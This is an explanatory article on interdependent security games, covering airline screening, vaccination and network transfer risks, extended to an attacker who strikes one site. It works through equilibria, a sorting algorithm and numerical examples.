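# Interdependent defence games: security investment and deterrence when an attacker chooses where to strike a network

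## Background: security decisions that depend on other people's security

An interdependent security game is a mathematical model in which several decision-makers each choose whether to pay for protection against a danger that can pass from one to another. The standard example is airline baggage. An airline can install equipment to screen every bag its own passengers check in, but it has little time to screen bags transferred from other carriers' flights. A bomb that one airline accepts without screening can therefore destroy the plane of another airline that screens all its own passengers' bags, so the benefit an airline gets from buying the equipment depends on whether other airlines buy it too.

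The usual illustration is the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, recount that terrorists checked in the bomb in Malta, at an airline with minimal security procedures. The bag moved to a Pan Am feeder flight at Frankfurt and then to flight 103 at Heathrow. Nobody inspected it at either airport, because staff at both assumed someone had inspected it in Malta.

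In the first models of this problem, bad events happen by chance. In *Interdependent Defense Games*, Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012) replaced chance with an attacker who chooses where to strike, and called the result an interdependent defence game. Most of its formal structure comes from the earlier models.

### Two airlines

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002; published in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* in 2003) starts with two identical airlines. Each decides independently whether to buy a screening system at cost C. A bomb exploding on one of its planes would cost it L. An airline that does not screen has a probability p of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane (the direct risk) and a probability q of loading one that is transferred to the other airline and explodes there (the transfer risk). Screening eliminates an airline's direct risk but does not protect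 it from bags transferred from the other airline.

Kunreuther and Heal also assume that losses do not add up, because a second bomb on a plane that has already been destroyed causes no further loss. So if neither airline screens, each expects to lose pL from its own bags plus (1 − p)qL from the other's, which add a loss only when its own bags have done no harm. Their illustrative numbers are p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and C = 185, with probabilities far above any real risk of a bomb. The expected costs are then as follows.

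| | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | A: 185, B: 185 | A: 285, B: 200 |
| **A does not invest** | A: 200, B: 285 | A: 280, B: 280 |

Each airline is a player in this game, and a player's best response is the choice that serves it best given what the others do. If B invests, A's best response is to invest, since 185 is less than 200. If B does not invest, A does better by not investing, since 280 is less than 285. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player is making a best response, so no player gains by changing its choice alone. This game has one equilibrium where both airlines invest and another where neither does. Each airline pays 95 more in the second, but neither can lower its cost by investing alone.

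Whether an airline invests in screening depends on how much screening costs. Below pL(1 − q), which is 180 here, an airline screens whatever the other does. Above pL, or 200, it never screens. Between 200 and 280 the airlines face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if both screened, but each prefers not to, even when the other does. Between 180 and 200 an airline prefers to screen only if the other does, so the problem is one of coordination, and a small incentive can solve it. At a cost of 185, for example, a fine of more than 5 for not screening would make screening the better choice whatever the other airline does. If neither airline was screening before, the fine would reduce each one's expected cost from 280 to 185.

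The game in the table has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A player using a mixed strategy chooses at random with set probabilities. (A choice without randomness is a pure strategy.) Suppose B invests with probability x. A's expected cost is then 185 + 100(1 − x) if it invests and 200 + 80(1 − x) if it doesn't. The two are equal at x = 1/4, so if each airline invests a quarter of the time, neither can do better by changing. Real airlines are unlikely to settle there, since A would invest outright if it thought B even slightly more likely than that to invest. But mixed strategies are still needed, because some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies.

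### Many sites, and the rule for investing

The same reasoning covers any number of decision-makers, which from here on are sites: airlines, flats in a building, computers on a network. Each site i has its own cost C, loss L and direct risk p. For each pair of sites there is a transfer risk q_ji, the probability that site i suffers the loss because of a transfer from site j when j has not invested. Kearns and Ortiz, in *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, write the expected cost to a site as a sum of three terms:

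- what the site spends on security, which is C or nothing;
- its expected direct loss, which is nothing if it invests and pL if it does not;
- its expected loss from transfers, which is rL if it invests and (1 − p)rL if it does not.

The total risk from others is r = 1 − s, where s is the product of 1 − q_ji over every other site j that has not invested. This product is the probability that no transfer does any harm. Multiplying the terms assumes, mainly for convenience, that the sources of risk are statistically independent. That assumption would fail for two flats with the same faulty wiring.

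Investing costs a site C + rL and not investing costs it [p + (1 − p)r]L. The first is smaller when C < pL(1 − r), or equivalently when

s > C/(pL).

The ratio on the right, a site's cost of security divided by its expected direct loss, is its investment threshold. A site invests in security only if its safety from the other sites meets this threshold. In the two-airline example, the threshold is 185/200, or 0.925. An airline whose neighbour does not screen has a safety of only 0.9, so it does not invest.

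A site has less reason to protect itself when the danger from other sites grows, as the expression pL(1 − r) shows. Security prevents a loss only when a direct hit would have struck the site and no transferred one would have. Such cases become rarer as the chance of a transferred hit rises, so the expected saving from security falls.

The size of this effect depends on what is spreading. A bomb explodes only once, so the risk from an airline that does not screen is divided among the others, and Kunreuther and Heal give each of n − 1 neighbours a share q/(n − 1). With ten airlines and the numbers above, an airline that screens while the other nine do not expects to lose 95.7 to transferred bags, slightly less than the 100 it would expect with a single neighbour that does not screen. It would still screen at any cost up to 180.9. A computer virus can infect every machine on the network, so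 the risk is not divided. With ten computers instead of ten airlines, the expected loss from the other nine is (1 − 0.9⁹)L, or about 613. The owner of the tenth would pay no more than 77.5 for protection, and this limit falls towards zero as the network grows.

### Security that also stops transfers

In the model so far, investment has no effect on transferred dangers. This assumption fits baggage screening and fire sprinklers, which can put out a small fire in one's own flat but not a large one arriving from next door. It does not fit vaccines, which protect people whatever the source of the infection. Chan and colleagues therefore gave each site a transfer vulnerability α, the probability that a transferred danger gets past the security of a site that has invested. (Heal and Kunreuther independently proposed a similar extension in 2007.) Investment stops only direct hits when α = 1, and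 stops all transferred dangers as well when α = 0. The value depends on the security measure rather than the industry. For years El Al was the exception among airlines because it screened transferred bags as well as its own, which puts its α near 0 when every other airline's was 1.

With α in the model, investing costs a site C + αrL, while not investing still costs it [p + (1 − p)r]L. Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from investing:

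L[p + (1 − p − α)r] − C.

The site invests when this is positive. Other sites affect its decision only through r, which falls whenever one of them invests. If α is greater than 1 − p, the bracket grows as r falls, so investment by others encourages the site to invest. If α is less than 1 − p, the bracket shrinks, so investment by others discourages it. If the two are equal, r drops out and the site compares C with pL, as it would if it were alone.

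The dividing line is at 1 − p because of the assumption that losses do not add up. A transferred danger harms an unprotected site only if no direct hit has already ruined it, which has probability 1 − p. It harms a protected site with probability α. If α is greater than 1 − p, transfers do more damage to protected sites than to unprotected ones, so a high risk from neighbours reduces the value of investing in security. If α is less than 1 − p, investing also reduces the damage from transfers, so it is worth most when the risk from neighbours is high.

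With α = 0, a higher cost of 240 and the other numbers as before, a site that invests gains 1,000 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) − 240 = 40 if the other site has not invested, and loses 40 (200 − 240 = −40) if it has. Each site wants to invest exactly when the other does not, so the pure equilibria are the two in which only one site invests. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, found the same pattern for two people deciding whether to be vaccinated. The extreme case is a disease such as smallpox, which people catch only from other people, so the direct risk is zero. The gain from a perfect vaccine is then rL − C, where r is the risk of catching the disease from others. Once everybody else has been vaccinated, r is also zero and the last person has no reason to get the vaccine, so universal vaccination is not an equilibrium. Universal refusal is not an equilibrium either if the vaccine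 is cheap and the disease common enough. In that case, even among identical people, some will choose vaccination and others will not.

Chan and Ortiz, in *Computing Nash Equilibria in Generalized Interdependent Security Games*, call sites with α above 1 − p followers and sites with α below it free riders. One population can contain both. They ran the game on the much-studied social network of a 34-member karate club, drawing each member's α at random around an average of 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.8. More members became followers as the average rose. At equilibrium, nearly all followers invested and no free riders did.

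### The graph of transfer risks

In most real settings, a site is exposed to only a few of the others. A fire in one flat spreads to the flats next door, above and below, and two airlines that share no connecting passengers exchange no bags. Kearns and Ortiz therefore represent the transfer risks as a directed graph, which is a network whose links run one way. Each site is a point, and an arrow runs from j to i wherever q_ji is greater than zero. Site j is then called a parent of i, and i a child of j. A site can have many parents and no children, or the reverse, and two sites can each be a parent of the other.

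A site's costs depend directly only on its own choice and the choices of its parents, the sites that can pass danger to it. This is because the model assumes that a danger transfers at most once, so a fire that has spread from one flat to a second does not go on to a third. Laszka, Felegyhazi and Buttyan, in *A Survey of Interdependent Information Security Games*, distinguish such models from epidemic ones, in which an infection keeps spreading as long as it finds unprotected hosts. The restriction is plainly wrong for an email worm but close to right for a bomb in a suitcase. It also means that large games can be described with far fewer numbers. Among 1,000 sites there are 999,000 ordered pairs, but if each site can pass danger to only four others, 4,000 numbers describe all the transfer risks.

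On any graph, games made up of followers tend to have the two equilibria of the baggage table, one in which everybody invests and one in which nobody does. Kearns and Ortiz explain why for the case α = 1. Investment by others can only make a site more willing to invest, so a site that would invest in some circumstances will invest when every other site has. Likewise, a site that would refuse in some circumstances will refuse when no other site has invested. If every site's choice depends on what the others do, both extremes are therefore equilibria. If security is so cheap or so expensive for some sites that their neighbours make no difference, one can fix those sites' choices first, check whether that settles any other site's choice, and repeat. This procedure always ends in a pure equilibrium, after a number of steps that grows no faster than the square of the number of sites.

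It finds only one equilibrium, however, which may not be the interesting one. In many apartment buildings, some owners have sprinklers and others do not. Kunreuther and Heal showed that identical sites never split this way in a pure equilibrium, so the split must come from differences between sites. With the numbers in the baggage table, if one airline's screening cost were 170 and the other's 210, the first would invest and the second would not. When sites and their links differ in more complicated ways, there can be many split equilibria, and finding them all is computationally hard in general.

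When sites can free-ride on each other's security, the game may have no pure equilibrium. Chan and Ortiz describe a ring in which each site has one parent and wants to invest only if that parent has not. With three sites, if the first invests, the second does not, so the third does, and then the first should not have. Assuming that the first does not invest also leads to a contradiction, and the same is true of any ring with an odd number of sites. Heal and Kunreuther's 2004 proof that a pure equilibrium always exists does not cover this case, because it relies on refusal to invest becoming more attractive when another site refuses, which holds for baggage screening but not for vaccination. A general theorem of John Nash shows that an equilibrium in mixed strategies always exists.

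### Where the chance of attack comes from

All of these results take p and q as given, but there is very little data for estimating them when attacks are deliberate. Chan and colleagues point out that such attacks are rare and that their probability is notoriously hard to estimate. Kearns and Ortiz simulated the baggage game with real flight reservations, which contained a good deal of information about transfers between carriers but none about bombs, so they gave every airline an arbitrary direct risk of 0.01.

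Better data would not fully solve this, because an attacker responds to what the sites do. Kunreuther and Heal noted this about burglary. If a thief picks one of n identical houses at random, each has a 1/n chance of a break-in. If one owner installs a visible alarm, the thief avoids that house and the risk to each of the others rises to 1/(n − 1). The alarm changes p for all the other owners, so a fixed p cannot represent this effect.

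In their 2003 paper, Heal and Kunreuther conceded that fixed probabilities do not fit terrorism, and they let the risk to unprotected airlines rise with the number of airlines that invest. They concluded that their main results still hold and that airlines become more willing to invest. But they assumed this rise rather than deriving it, and they also had to assume that the total risk from others still falls as more airlines invest. The model does not include a terrorist with aims and costs, so it cannot be used to work out how much the risk to the remaining airlines should rise, or when an attacker would give up. A survey by Laszka and colleagues found that most models of interdependent security likewise treat attackers as a persistent outside threat and not as players.

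Chan and colleagues made the attacker a player, so the probability of an attack on each site is a result of the equilibrium instead of an input. In *Interdependent Defense Games with Applications to Internet Security* (2017), the analyst must still estimate the probability that an attack launched at a given site succeeds, the probability that it transfers to each neighbour, and the attacker's cost of trying.

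## How the attacker enters the model

An interdependent defence game has n sites and one attacker. Each site i either invests in security (a_i = 1) or does not (a_i = 0). The attacker chooses whether to strike each site (b_i = 1) or not (b_i = 0). The sites and the attacker choose at the same time, so the attacker cannot inspect the defences first. Chan and colleagues point out that most earlier attacker-defender models of networks had only one defender, who guarded the whole network. In their game, each site pays for its own security and considers only its own losses.

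### What a strike sets off

In the chance version of the game, site i has a direct risk p_i and a transfer risk q_ij for each child j. Each of these numbers combines the likelihood of an attack on site i with the likelihood that the attack does harm. Chan and colleagues separated the two:

p_i = b_i p̂_i and q_ij = b_i q̂_ij.

Here p̂_i is the probability that an attack on site i succeeds there if site i has not invested, and q̂_ij is the probability that, under the same condition, an attack on site i passes undetected to site j and does its damage there instead. If the attacker does not attack site i, b_i is zero and so are all the risks that start at i. Investment by site i also removes these risks, as in the earlier games.

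In an example with two airlines, A and B, each has p̂ = 0.6, q̂ = 0.3 and L = 1,000. If A does not screen, a bomb checked in there destroys A's plane with probability 0.6 and B's with probability 0.3, and fails with probability 0.1. Chan and colleagues require p̂_i and the q̂_ij for all of i's children to sum to at most 1, because an attack can harm the site where it starts or one of that site's children, but not both. This limit suits a bomb better than a computer virus. But the formulas for a single attack, derived below, do not depend on it, so they would also hold for a virus that damaged its first host and several neighbours at once.

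A site's expected cost has the same form as before. Let r_i be the total risk of a transfer to site i, and α_i the site's transfer vulnerability. Then the site expects to pay

- C_i + α_i r_i L_i if it invests;
- [b_i p̂_i + (1 − b_i p̂_i) r_i] L_i if it does not.

A parent adds to r_i only if the attacker strikes it and it has not invested.

The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. Its payoff is the sum of all the sites' expected losses, minus a cost C⁰_i for each site i that it strikes. These losses exclude the sites' spending on security, but including it would not change the attacker's best choice, since the attacker cannot affect it. C⁰_i combines the costs of planning, carrying out the attack, and risking capture or retaliation into a single number, which is subtracted whether or not the attack succeeds.

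Treating the sites' losses as the attacker's gains is a strong simplification. It describes a saboteur better than a thief, since someone who steals a hospital's records may gain far less than the hospital loses. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many other payoff functions are possible. Theirs needs little extra data, because an analyst who already has an estimate of every site's loss only has to add the cost of striking each one.

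### At most one attack

As defined so far, the attacker can strike any combination of the n sites, which gives 2ⁿ options, and a mixed strategy would need a probability for each one. Chan and colleagues later tried the model on a map of the Internet with about 27,000 sites, for which 2ⁿ has more than 8,000 digits. They considered allowing every combination computationally unworkable, and also unrealistic because it gives the attacker far too much power. Even if the attacker could strike only two sites at once, that map would have about 367 million pairs of targets.

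The attacker can strike at most one of the n sites, so it has n + 1 options, including not attacking. A mixed strategy assigns probability y₀ to not attacking and probabilities y₁, …, yₙ to striking the respective sites, and these probabilities add up to 1.

*Interdependent Defense Games with Applications to Internet Security* adds that the restriction excludes only simultaneous attacks, so the attacker may strike again later. But the game has only one round, so each new attack would have to be a new game. The restriction also fits some of the intended applications poorly. *Computing Nash Equilibrium in Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan and Ortiz, 2015) gives the 2006 transatlantic aircraft plot as an example of what the model can represent, but the plotters meant to blow up several airliners at once.

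As in the earlier games, an attack can transfer only once. Chan and colleagues argue that an attacker with no fixed target has little use for a plan that relies on several transfers in a row, because such plans are complex, slow and costly. Chan and Ortiz suggest a crude way to represent longer chains by drawing an arrow from site i directly to a site two steps away and giving it its own transfer probability. That probability would be fixed, so security at the site in between would not lower it.

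### The value of each target

With at most one attack, the formulas become much simpler. The transfer risk r_i was one minus a product with a factor for each parent. Now the attacker can strike at most one parent, so at most one factor differs from 1, and the product reduces to a sum over the parents j of site i:

r_i = Σ_j b_j (1 − a_j) q̂_ji.

If the attacker strikes i itself, r_i is zero, because there is no second attack that could arrive from a parent.

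The attacker's payoff adds up the losses of the sites that suffer them. Since every loss now goes back to a single strike, the same total can be grouped by the site where the attack starts. Suppose the attacker strikes site i. If i has invested, the attack does no damage and the attacker is out of pocket by C⁰_i. If i has not invested, the expected damage at i is p̂_iL_i. At each child j it is q̂_ijL_j if j has not invested, and α_j times that if j has. When j invests with probability x_j, the average of the two is q̂_ij(x_jα_j + 1 − x_j)L_j. Site i is unprotected with probability 1 − x_i, and the sites randomise independently, so the expected payoff from striking i is

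U_i(x) = (1 − x_i)[p̂_iL_i + Σ_j q̂_ij(x_jα_j + 1 − x_j)L_j] − C⁰_i,

where j runs over the children of i. The attacker's overall expected payoff is Σ_i y_iU_i(x), the average of these values weighted by the probability of striking each site.

For the two airlines, let C⁰ = 100 and α = 0.5. Striking A is worth 600 + 300 − 100 = 800 to the attacker if neither airline has invested, and 600 + 150 − 100 = 650 if only B has. If A has invested, striking A is worth −100 whatever B has done. If A invests with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.2, the expected value of striking A is 0.5 × (600 + 270) − 100 = 335, and that of striking B is 0.8 × (600 + 225) − 100 = 560, so the attacker should always strike B.

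The attacker's best choice is to strike a site with the highest U_i, or no site if every U_i is negative. Randomising among several sites is optimal only if they tie for the highest value, and leaving some chance of no attack is optimal only if that value is zero or less.

The formula also shows whose investment in security makes site i a less attractive target. If i invests, an attack there can do no damage, either to i or to its children. If a child invests, only that child's term falls, and not at all if the child's α is 1. Investment by i's parents has no effect on i's appeal as a target.

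### When a site invests

If the attacker strikes each site j with probability y_j, the expected transfer risk to site i is r_i = Σ_j y_j(1 − x_j)q̂_ji. Without security, the site expects to lose (y_i p̂_i + r_i)L_i. The two probabilities can simply be added, because a single attack cannot reach the site both directly and through a parent. With security, the site expects to pay C_i + α_i r_i L_i. Investing is therefore cheaper when

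y_i p̂_i + (1 − α_i) r_i > C_i/L_i.

The left side contains the direct risk and the transfer risk that security removes. Dividing both sides by p̂_i leaves the investment threshold, Δ̂_i = C_i/(p̂_iL_i), on the right. When α_i is 1, the transfer term disappears and the site invests if y_i > Δ̂_i.

If the two sides are equal, any probability of investing is as good for the site as any other. Expected costs are linear in x_i, so x_i can also represent partial investment. For example, an airline with x_i = 0.3 might screen a random 30% of its bags for 30% of the full cost.

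In the single-attack game, other sites' investment never encourages a site to invest, as long as the attacker's strategy stays the same. Their investment can change only r_i, which falls, and the rule multiplies r_i by 1 − α_i, which is never negative. Investing therefore becomes less worthwhile if α_i is below 1, and is unaffected if α_i is 1. Chan and Ortiz drew the line between followers and free riders at α = 1 − p in the chance version. In the single-attack game the line is at α = 1, so there are no followers.

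The baggage example from the chance version shows what causes the change. Suppose the attacker strikes A, B or neither, each with probability 1/3. Each airline then has a direct risk of 0.2 and a transfer risk of 0.1, as in that example. With C = 185 and α = 1, A's expected costs are as follows.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's cost, chance events | A's cost, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests | Invests | 185 | 185 |
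| Invests | Does not invest | 285 | 285 |
| Does not invest | Invests | 200 | 200 |
| Does not invest | Does not invest | 280 | 300 |

Only the last row differs. With independent chance events, two bombs would reach A's plane with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the second would do no further harm. This overlap reduces A's expected loss by 20, just enough to make A prefer not to invest when B doesn't. With a single attacker there is no overlap, so A invests whatever B does, and the coordination problem disappears. If security cost 240 and α were 0.5, A would invest if B had not (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, more than 0.24) but not if B had (0.2, less than 0.24).

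This reasoning depends on the single-attack restriction. If the attacker decided on each site independently, overlaps would return and the dividing line would be at 1 − y_i p̂_i. The reasoning also holds the attacker's strategy fixed, whereas in the full game the attacker responds. Once B has invested, striking B is worth −100 to the attacker, so an attacker who had been dividing the risk between the two airlines would turn to A, and A would have more reason to invest. This is the burglar-alarm effect, but here it follows from the attacker's payoff and need not be assumed. When α is below 1, one site's investment therefore gives its neighbours less reason to invest by lowering the risk of a transfer, and more reason by raising the risk of a direct strike.

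### Two conditions on the costs

Chan and colleagues impose two conditions on every site. The first is that security costs something, but less than the expected loss from a direct attack:

0 < C_i < p̂_iL_i.

This puts the investment threshold between 0 and 1, so a site prefers to invest if it is certain the attacker will strike it. The stated reason for the condition is that a site with more expensive security would never invest, whatever the other sites did. That is correct when α is 1, but not always when α is lower, because such a site might still invest to protect itself against transfers. Suppose p̂_i = 0.2, α_i = 0 and security costs 0.3 of the possible loss, so the condition fails. If the attacker is sure to strike an unprotected parent, and q̂ from that parent is 0.5, the site is still better off investing, since 0.5 is more than 0.3. The condition therefore excludes some games with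 α below 1 in which the site has a real decision to make.

The second condition concerns the attacker's cost:

0 < C⁰_i < p̂_iL_i + Σ_j q̂_ij α_j L_j.

The right-hand side is the expected damage from striking site i when i has not invested and all its children have. Because C⁰ is below this limit, an unprotected site is always worth striking, whether or not its neighbours have invested. For the two airlines with α = 0.5, the limit is 600 + 150 = 750, well above the assumed C⁰ of 100.

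Chan and colleagues justify this condition with a similar argument, that without it the attacker would never attack and the game would be trivial. Again, the argument is exact when α is 1. The children's investment then makes no difference to the damage, so the attacker never strikes a site that fails the condition, and that site never invests. When α is below 1, the condition is stricter than the argument requires, because a site that fails it can still be worth striking while its children are unprotected. For example, if C⁰ were 800 for the two airlines, the condition would fail, but striking A when neither had invested would still gain the attacker 900 − 800 = 100.

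### Why there is no equilibrium in pure strategies

Under these two conditions, no single-attack game has an equilibrium in which everyone's choice is certain. If the attacker is sure to strike A in the two-airline example with α = 0.5 and C = 185, A invests, because 185 is less than the 600 it would otherwise expect to lose. The attacker then does better by striking B, which is worth 650. B therefore invests, and A, which no longer faces any risk, stops paying for security. That makes A the better target again, and the cycle repeats.

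The general proof, which Chan and colleagues give in their supplementary material, supposes that there is a pure equilibrium and considers two cases.

1. *The attacker strikes some site k.* Site k cannot have invested, since the attacker would then lose C⁰_k and do better by striking nobody. The only attack is at k, so no attack can reach k from a parent. Without security, k expects to lose p̂_kL_k; with it, k would pay C_k, which is less by the first condition. Site k would therefore change its choice and invest.
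2. *The attacker strikes nobody.* Security then costs money and prevents nothing, so no site invests. But by the second condition every unprotected site is worth striking, so the attacker would change to attacking one of them.

In both cases a player gains by changing strategy, so there is no pure equilibrium. The second case requires only that at least one site is worth striking when nobody has invested, which is weaker than the second condition.

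The single-attack restriction, on the other hand, is essential. Suppose the attacker could strike both airlines at once, with α = 1 and C = 500, which still satisfies both conditions. If neither airline invests, each expects to lose 720. An airline that invested alone would pay 500 and still expect to lose 300 from the other's bags, for a total of 800. The attacker gets 1,240 from striking both airlines, compared with 800 from striking one. Nobody gains by changing, so there is a pure equilibrium in which neither airline invests and the attacker strikes both.

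When there is at most one attack, every equilibrium is in mixed strategies, and Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists. In equilibrium, a site that randomises must be indifferent between investing and not investing, so the attack probabilities must satisfy y_i p̂_i + (1 − α_i)r_i = C_i/L_i for that site. The attacker must be indifferent among all the sites it might strike, so the sites' probabilities of investing must give those targets the same value U_i.

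## The equilibrium when security stops only direct attacks

In 2012, Chan and colleagues completely solved the single-attack game for the case where α is 1, meaning that security at a site stops direct attacks but no transferred ones. Their solution is simple enough to apply to networks with many thousands of sites. The game is much harder to solve when α is below 1.

### A star with the attacker at the centre

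With α = 1, site i's decision depends only on its probability of a direct strike, y_i. It invests if y_i is above its investment threshold, Δ̂_i = C_i/(p̂_iL_i), does not invest if y_i is below it, and is indifferent if the two are equal. Other sites' choices still affect how much site i loses, but not whether it should invest.

The attacker's problem becomes simpler too. A child's investment no longer reduces the damage from a transfer, so the expected damage from striking site i when i is unprotected is a fixed number:

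L̄_i = p̂_iL_i + Σ_j q̂_ijL_j,

where j runs over the children of i. The value of striking i is (1 − x_i)L̄_i − C⁰_i, which depends on i's investment and nobody else's. The condition on the attacker's costs is now just C⁰_i < L̄_i. It ensures that the net gain from striking an unprotected site, M̄_i = L̄_i − C⁰_i, is always positive.

*Interdependent Defense Games with Applications to Internet Security* describes the result as a star, with the attacker at the centre and each site linked only to the attacker. The network of transfers matters only through the totals L̄_i. The sites still influence one another indirectly, because the attacker's probabilities must add up to 1. If the attacker strikes one site more often, it must strike another less often or hold back less often.

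### Three cases

In equilibrium, the attacker never strikes a site with a probability above that site's threshold. If it did, the site would certainly invest, and the attacker would gain nothing from a strike there and lose C⁰_i.

If the attacker strikes a site with a probability below the site's threshold, the site does not invest, and striking it is worth M̄_i to the attacker. This is more than zero, the value of not attacking, so the attacker always attacks while any site's probability of being struck is below its threshold.

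Each threshold Δ̂_i therefore caps the probability that the attacker can assign to site i. The attacker has a total probability of 1 to distribute, and can assign some of it to not attacking only if every site is at its cap. The equilibrium depends on whether the thresholds add up to less than 1, exactly 1 or more than 1.

**Sum below 1.** The sites cannot absorb all the probability, so some is left for not attacking, and every site must be at its threshold:

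y_i = Δ̂_i and y₀ = 1 − Σ_i Δ̂_i.

The attacker sometimes strikes each site and sometimes strikes nobody, so all these options must be worth the same to it. Not attacking is worth zero. Setting (1 − x_i)L̄_i − C⁰_i to zero gives

x_i = 1 − C⁰_i/L̄_i.

Every site invests some of the time and none invests all of the time. There is only one such equilibrium.

**Sum above 1.** The attacker cannot bring every site up to its threshold, so at least one site is below it and an attack is certain. Let v be the attacker's expected payoff in equilibrium. No target can be worth more than v, and the attacker strikes only targets worth exactly v. What happens at each site then depends on its net gain:

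- If M̄_i is greater than v, the site must invest some of the time, since it would otherwise be worth more than v. A site invests only if the attacker strikes it with probability Δ̂_i, so y_i = Δ̂_i. Its value must then equal v, which gives x_i = 1 − (v + C⁰_i)/L̄_i.
- If M̄_i is less than v, the site is not worth striking even when unprotected. The attacker leaves it alone and it does not invest.
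- If M̄_i equals v, the site does not invest, and the attacker strikes it with whatever probability remains, up to Δ̂_i.

The attacker thus assigns probability to the most valuable targets first, filling each before moving to the next, until it has no probability left. The last site to receive any is the marginal site, and its net gain determines v.

**When the sum is exactly 1**, every site is at its threshold and the attacker always attacks, so y₀ = 0. All sites must be worth the same to the attacker, but this common value v can be anything from zero to the smallest M̄_i, because no site is below its threshold and there is no chance of not attacking to fix it. Each such v gives an equilibrium with x_i = 1 − (v + C⁰_i)/L̄_i, so the equilibria form a line. A tiny change in one site's costs, or the addition of another site, makes the sum differ from 1.

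In a large network the sum will usually be above 1. With 1,000 sites, it is below 1 only if security costs a site, on average, less than a thousandth of its expected loss from a direct attack.

### The sorting algorithm

When the thresholds add up to 1 or less, the formulas above give the answer directly. When they add up to more than 1, the only difficulty is finding out which sites the attacker will strike. A network of n sites has 2ⁿ possible sets of targets, but the argument about capacities rules out almost all of them, because the attacker never skips a more valuable site for a less valuable one. Chan and colleagues turned this into a short procedure:

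1. Calculate Δ̂_i, L̄_i and M̄_i for every site.
2. Sort the sites by M̄_i, from highest to lowest.
3. Go down the list adding up the thresholds until the total reaches or passes 1. The site where this happens is the marginal site, and v is its M̄.
4. For each site above it, set y_i = Δ̂_i and x_i = 1 − (v + C⁰_i)/L̄_i.
5. Give the marginal site the remaining attack probability, and set its investment to zero.
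6. For each site below it, set both probabilities to zero.

If other sites have the same M̄ as the marginal site, they can share the remaining probability with it in any way that gives no site more than its threshold.

Sorting takes time proportional to n log n, and calculating the L̄_i takes one pass through the links. Chan and colleagues knew of only one other non-trivial kind of game for which an algorithm finds every equilibrium in polynomial time. Kearns and Ortiz had solved that game, the chance version in which each site is equally likely to pass danger to any other.

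A later game shows how much the star structure simplifies finding the equilibrium. In *Attack and Interception in Networks*, Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta (2021) let an attacker choose both a target and a path to it through the network, and any site along the path may intercept the attack. There too, the rest of the equilibrium follows from a few equations once the set of targets is known, but finding that set is harder because the protection of one site depends on the sites in front of it. *Computation of Nash Equilibria of Attack and Defense Games on Networks* (Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński, 2023) gives an algorithm for this game that takes time proportional to n⁴. For 1,000 sites, n⁴ is a trillion, while n log n is about 10,000.

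The sorting uses the difference between damage and cost, whereas the closing summary of *Interdependent Defense Games with Applications to Internet Security* refers to a ratio, which can give a different order. Suppose that striking one site does damage of 100 at a cost of 50, and striking another does damage of 40 at a cost of 4. The ratio of damage to cost is 2 for the first site and 10 for the second, but an attacker with a single strike prefers the first because the net gain is 50 rather than 36.

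### An example with three sites

Suppose an attack can transfer from site 1 to sites 2 and 3, and there are no other links. Let p̂ = 0.5 at every site, q̂ = 0.2 on both links and C⁰ = 20 at every site. Sites 1 and 2 each stand to lose 100, and site 3 stands to lose 80. An attack on site 1 when it is unprotected causes expected damage of 50 at site 1, 20 at site 2 and 16 at site 3.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
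|---|---|---|---|
| Possible loss, L | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Expected damage from a strike if unprotected, L̄ | 86 | 50 | 40 |
| Attacker's net gain, M̄ | 66 | 30 | 20 |

If security costs 10, the thresholds are 10/50, 10/50 and 10/40, or 0.2, 0.2 and 0.25. They add up to 0.65, so the attacker does not attack with probability 0.35. If security costs 20, the thresholds double to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. The running total is 0.4 after site 1, 0.8 after site 2 and 1.3 after site 3, so site 3 is the marginal site, with an attack probability of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and v is 20. If security costs 30, the total passes 1 at site 2, and the attacker ignores site 3.

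| Cost of security | Attack probabilities (sites 1, 2, 3) | No attack | Investment probabilities (sites 1, 2, 3) | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.77, 0.6, 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0 | 0.53, 0.2, 0 | 20 |
| 30 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0 | 0.42, 0, 0 | 30 |

In the first row, all three sites are indifferent between investing in security and going without it. Without security, site 1 expects to lose 0.2 × 50 = 10, which equals the cost of security. Site 2 also expects to lose 10 from a direct strike, plus 0.93 from transfers that security doesn't prevent, so its total expected cost is 10.93 with or without security. Site 3 expects a direct loss of 0.25 × 40 = 10 and a transfer loss of 0.74, so its total is 10.74 either way. For the attacker, the expected damage from a strike is 0.233 × 86 at site 1, 0.4 × 50 at site 2 and 0.5 × 40 at site 3. Each of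 these is 20, which equals the cost of the strike, so the attacker is indifferent between all three targets and not attacking.

In the second row, sites 1 and 2 are again indifferent between paying 20 for security and going without it, because each expects to lose 0.4 × 50 = 20 from a direct strike. Site 3 expects to lose only 0.2 × 40 = 8 that way, so it strictly prefers not to pay 20 for security. The expected damage from a strike is now 40 at every site, so striking any of them is worth 20 to the attacker, which is more than holding back is worth.

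When security costs 10, the attacker is most likely to strike site 3, the least valuable target. The attack probabilities here depend only on the thresholds, and site 3 has the highest threshold because it has the least to lose. If the attacker struck site 3 less often, it would stop investing and become worth 20 to the attacker, while the other two sites would still be worth nothing, so the attacker would switch to site 3.

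The thresholds also limit the number of targets. If every threshold is at least δ and the sum is above 1, the attacker fills fewer than 1/δ sites before it reaches the marginal one. For example, if security costs every site at least 5% of its expected direct loss, the attacker has at most 20 targets, however large the network, unless several sites tie at the margin. Chan and colleagues' bound of fewer than 1/δ targets leaves out the marginal site. In the second row, the lowest threshold is 0.4 and 1/0.4 is 2.5, so their bound would allow at most two targets, but the attacker has three.

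### When there is more than one equilibrium

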